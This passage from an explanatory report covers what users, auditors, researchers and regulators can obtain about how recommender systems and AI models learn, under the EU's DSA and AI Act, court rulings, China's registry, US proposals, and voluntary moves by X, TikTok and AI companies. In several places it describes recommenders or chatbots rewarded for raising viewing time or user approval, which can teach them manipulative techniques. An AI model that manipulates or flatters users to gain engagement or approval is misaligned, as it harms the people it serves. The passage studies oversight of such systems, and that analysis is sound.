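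Privacy is a strong reason not to publish training logs, which record what people watched and when. Removing the names is not enough to protect people. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could identify subscribers in anonymous film ratings released by Netflix by matching the ratings with public reviews. A reviewer would need some of these records to check how long after a recommendation a click still counts in the training data, but a sample with coded names would be enough. The objective and the rule for choosing between versions contain no personal data, so privacy is no reason to withhold them from anyone.

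Some companies may not want to be investigated. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* describes meetings in which some platforms alluded to possible legal action against researchers and campaign groups.

### Who can see what under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as TikTok, Instagram and X. It does not cover a bank's credit model or a hospital's risk score.

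Users get the least information. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, and to explain why some matter more than others. Only one of the two video apps with identical click probabilities rewards its recommender for changing people, but both developers could truthfully write that their app recommends videos the user is likely to click.

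Article 37 of the DSA requires a yearly independent audit, which the platform pays for. The auditor can demand all relevant data and enter the platform's premises. According to the law firm Freshfields, auditors assess how well the platform's measures reduce the risks it has identified and how transparent its algorithmic processes are. The DSA has no rule against rewarding a recommender for changing people, so an auditor could pass a platform that does this. But platforms must assess serious risks to users' mental wellbeing, and an auditor could reasonably ask whether the platform considered its A/B test metrics in that assessment. The public may never see the answer, because the platform can remove confidential information from the published report.

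Article 40 offers outsiders the most promising route to studying the learning process. It lets approved researchers request internal data to study "systemic risks" such as harm to mental health. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) contains the detailed rules, which took effect on 29 October 2025 according to *Technical conditions and procedures*, a notice from Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission. The regulation lists data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests on new features as examples of what researchers can request.

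A researcher could ask a video app for records of every live test of its recommender in the past year, including the versions that lost. If the versions that kept teenagers watching later at night usually won, the tests were probably an outer loop that rewarded this effect. The platform might object that a retrained model is not a "new feature", but the list gives only examples, and researchers can ask for other data.

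The regulation also requires platforms to supply documents that explain the data, such as changelogs and descriptions of the system's architecture. It deals throughout with access to data and doesn't mention training code, so a request to run a platform's learning algorithm in a toy environment would probably fail.

### Trade secrets and delays

Researchers apply to a national regulator, which sends the platform a formal request if it approves. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the project and promise to publish their results free of charge, though the data may stay private.

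The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. The European Commission says that commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusal. They can justify stricter conditions, such as a secure computing environment that logs everything the researchers do. The regulator has to consider how likely and how serious the harm would be, and how far such conditions would prevent it.

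The procedure can take about 33 weeks. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application. The platform then has 15 days to object, and the regulator has another 15 to respond. If the platform still disagrees, it can propose mediation, which the regulator may decline. Requesting mediation, choosing a mediator and holding the talks can take another 65 working days. A model with a new release every five hours, like Cursor's Composer at its fastest, would go through about 1,100 versions in 33 weeks. Researchers would therefore do better to request records of past tests and launches than access to the current model, if the platform has kept them.

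Researchers also need to know what to ask for. Platforms must publish a catalogue of their available data, and researchers may request data it leaves out, but someone outside the company may never learn that a particular retention metric exists.

### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission can go much further. Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a platform to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its recommender on request. Article 69 lets officials inspect the company's premises and, while there, ask for explanations of its algorithms and copy its records. Under Article 72, reproduced in Prighter's *Monitoring actions* (2025), the Commission can order a company to give access to its databases and algorithms and to keep documents it might otherwise delete.

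The Commission has used some of these powers on a learning system. In January 2025 it told X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and any recent changes. It also ordered X to preserve documents about changes made during the rest of that year. Such documents can show how a system developed, which no test of the current version can do.

| Who | Legal basis | What they can obtain about learning | Main gap |
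|---|---|---|---|
| Users | DSA, Article 27 | Main ranking parameters | Training and choice of versions |
| Yearly auditor | DSA, Article 37 | Any relevant data or explanation | Checks only compliance with the DSA |
| Approved researchers | DSA, Article 40 | Data on users and recommendations, A/B test results | Probably no training code or training access |
| European Commission | DSA, Articles 40, 69 and 72 | Explanations, code, documents and test records | Only the largest platforms |
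| AI Office | AI Act, Articles 53, 91 and 92 | Documents on training and objectives, access to the model | Training access not mentioned |

The Commission could use its powers to get answers to all six questions about data, credit, metrics, inputs, updates and control groups that bear on manipulation risk. But it has to ask them, and it must protect the platform's trade secrets when it gets the answers. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* gives the wording of the duty to protect trade secrets. Because of this duty, a regulator may know how a recommender learns years before anyone else does.

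### Enforcement so far

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. The breaches were a misleading blue tick for paying accounts, a poor database of advertisements, and a failure to give researchers access to public data, according to Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* adds that X's procedures for researchers were full of obstacles and that the company had 90 working days to fix them. The fine did not concern how X's recommender learns.

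In October 2025, the Commission reached preliminary findings about researchers' access to TikTok, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding*. Access to public posts would not reveal a learning algorithm, but researchers need it for outside experiments that measure a feed's influence.

Cases about addictive design come closer to manipulation risk. In February 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. The Commission based them on TikTok's internal data and documents, the company's answers to repeated requests, published research and interviews with experts (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It criticised TikTok for ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night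 and how often users open it.

Those signs also matter when a company chooses between versions. A company that compares versions by total viewing time, and doesn't measure compulsive use, could keep choosing versions that increase viewing time by causing compulsive use. The Commission's summary doesn't describe how TikTok chooses between versions.

In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary view on Instagram and Facebook. Meta must change key features or face a fine that could reach billions of euros, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026). By September, neither Meta nor TikTok had made an offer that would let the Commission close the cases, its spokesperson told reporters. Eunews (2026) reports that 52 members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission to move faster, after Meta settled with 48 American states over claims that it had deliberately made its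 platforms addictive to teenagers.

The most informative findings about a recommender came in November 2026, when the Commission objected to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's For You feed, in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission believes TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something. The Commission suggests disabling viewing time as a recommendation signal and testing the algorithm regularly. TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate", as Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports.

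If the Commission is right about viewing time, outsiders have learned something important about how the feed responds to people. But even a model that has stopped learning can produce a rabbit hole, so the finding doesn't show that TikTok's learning process gains by making users sadder or more predictable. The remedy might also miss an outer loop, the choice between versions of the recommender. If TikTok stopped using viewing time to rank videos but still chose versions by total viewing time, it could end up choosing one that drew people into long sessions.

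### The AI Act

The AI Act, another EU law, covers the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Article 53 and Annex XI require a provider to document how it trained such a model and to give the documents on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. The documents must include, among other things, "what the model is designed to optimise for", the main design choices, and the sources of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also describe later adaptations such as fine-tuning.

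Documentation under Annex XI should have mentioned the thumbs-up reward that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in April 2025. It might not have given the reward's weight relative to the others, because the annex requires only the "relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". The annex covers the objective and the data source well, but it has no entry for how often the provider updates the model or how it chooses between versions in live tests.

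The Commission can fill such gaps under Article 91 by requesting any further information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Evaluators can get access through an interface or by other technical means, "including source code". Article 92 covers access to the model, so it's unclear whether evaluators could have the provider's training procedure run on their own data. These powers have applied since August 2026. Article 78 requires officials to ask only for what they strictly need and to keep trade secrets confidential.

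A new Article 75a extends the AI Office's powers over AI systems, including chatbots whose provider also built the underlying model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* gives the office all the powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks product safety. The office can also order companies to provide access to these systems, explain them, and retain data and documents, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*.

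Article 5 of the Act also prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission recognises in its February 2025 guidelines that a system can learn such techniques without anyone intending it, for instance when training on human feedback rewards them.

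Because an effect is enough, a regulator does not have to show that the learning algorithm rewarded the manipulation, but it must still show distortion and harm, which is difficult without experiments. The shift in political opinions that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X would be hard to fit into this definition, since a person can change their mind without losing the ability to make an informed decision. The ban does not cover an incentive that has not yet affected a learner's behavior. A regulator that finds such an incentive in the training records would have to rely on the rules about assessing and reducing risk.

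### Two rulings on secret scores

Courts have dealt with secret predictors mainly when somebody challenged a particular decision. *State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen a score for his risk of reoffending. The score came from COMPAS, a commercial program, and its developer would not reveal how the program weighted different factors. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, partly because he could check the answers and records that had gone into the score, and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

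The court did require a written warning to judges about the score's limits, including the secrecy of the weights. The warning must also say that developers have to keep monitoring such tools and adjusting them as populations change. But the court did not ask whether sentences influenced by the score would later affect the data used to adjust it.

The EU Court of Justice gave individuals stronger rights in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be.

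If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. A national law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. Regulators could use the same procedure for a learning algorithm. But the right to an explanation concerns how a company used one person's data to reach a result. An applicant could find out that a higher income would have got her the contract, and still not know whether the lender's next model will be trained on defaults that the lender's high interest rates helped cause.

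### China and the United States

Since March 2022, China has required companies to register the recommendation algorithms they use in services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching such a service, the provider must report the algorithm's type and purpose to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submit a self-assessment. The regulations also forbid models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and require providers to review their models, data and results regularly.

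The public can see only short descriptions of the registered algorithms, while the self-assessments go to the regulator. Outsiders therefore learn that a system exists and roughly what it does, but little about over what period it earns credit or how its developer selects versions. A filing made at launch can't describe later live tests, although providers must update it when the registered details change.

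The United States has no federal law like the DSA. *TikTok's safety experiment* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 two senators gave TikTok until 1 September to answer 13 questions about a safety experiment on 15 million American users. Records of an experiment that large could show a great deal about how the company measures success. But a letter from two senators can't compel a company to produce anything without a subpoena, for example from a congressional committee or a court.

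Some state legislators want outside audits of AI developers, the subject of Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let California's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm. Each organisation would propose its own rules, including what developers must disclose to it. One organisation could demand records of live comparisons while another accepted a summary of safety tests, and developers might prefer the second.

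Under the 2025 text of AB 1405, auditors would enrol with a state agency, and people could report them for misconduct. This could make audits more trustworthy, but it would not give auditors a right to see what a developer wants to withhold.

### X's published code

X has voluntarily published more than most social networks. In March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, it released code that showed how its recommender selected and ranked posts, but outsiders could not reproduce the feed without the trained models and the data.

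Readers of the 2023 code also found labels that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter's engineers, who soon removed the labels, said they had used them only to collect statistics. If so, the labels did not affect the ranking directly, but they showed which groups the company tracked when it measured the effects of a change, and such measurements can influence which version it keeps. The labels were thus an accidental hint of a possible outer loop, which the main ranking formula would not have shown.

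When X released the code for a newer recommender in January 2026, Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed. In May, X added a miniature model that researchers can use to test how the published design responds to different inputs, but they can't assume the full model in the live app behaves the same way.

To assess manipulation risk, an outsider would still need the dates and sources of the training data, the current weights in the scoring formula and the test results used to decide past launches. X could publish those results without helping spammers much, for example by reporting the metric and the winning margin six months after each test. Even with complete records, an outsider couldn't predict which of several equally good models training will produce.

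### TikTok's American algorithm

TikTok's US business provides for continuing review, but for a different purpose. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect data or influence what Americans see. The venture set up in January 2026 therefore keeps the recommender in the US cloud of Oracle, a software company and investor in the venture, and retrains it on American users' data. Silver Lake's announcement describes Oracle as a security partner that helps review the source code.

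A reviewer in this position could see far more than an outsider, including the recommender's objective and every change to it. But the reviewer's job is to find foreign interference and security holes. Code that rewards the recommender for keeping people on the app would be neither, so Oracle would have no obvious reason to report it. As an investor, Oracle also gains if people use the app more.

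The amount of code is another difficulty. In 2024 the US Justice Department argued in court against relying on a similar plan. It put TikTok's source code at about two billion lines and cited an Oracle estimate that reviewing them would take three years. By then, much of the code would have changed. A reviewer interested in manipulation risk could start with the much smaller part that builds training examples, calculates the loss and compares versions. Someone who knows the system would have to locate that code, and the reviewer would have to check that nothing relevant was missing.

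Retraining on American data also changes whose reactions the model learns from, but it doesn't remove the feedback loop, because the clicks in that data come from users who were already watching what the recommender selected for them.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month both companies and four others signed an accord with the White House that includes an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

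Embedded evaluators could learn things that are missing from documents by attending the meetings where staff choose between versions and asking why a model that users liked less was dropped or kept. The outside researchers OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack did not have this opportunity.

How much these promises help with manipulation risk depends on their terms. Amodei's essay is about how quickly AI is becoming more capable, so evaluators may focus on dangers such as hacking and have little time to examine training on users' thumbs-up ratings. They would need permission to choose their own questions, see the results of live tests and publish their findings without the company's approval. The company can also end the arrangement unless a law requires it.
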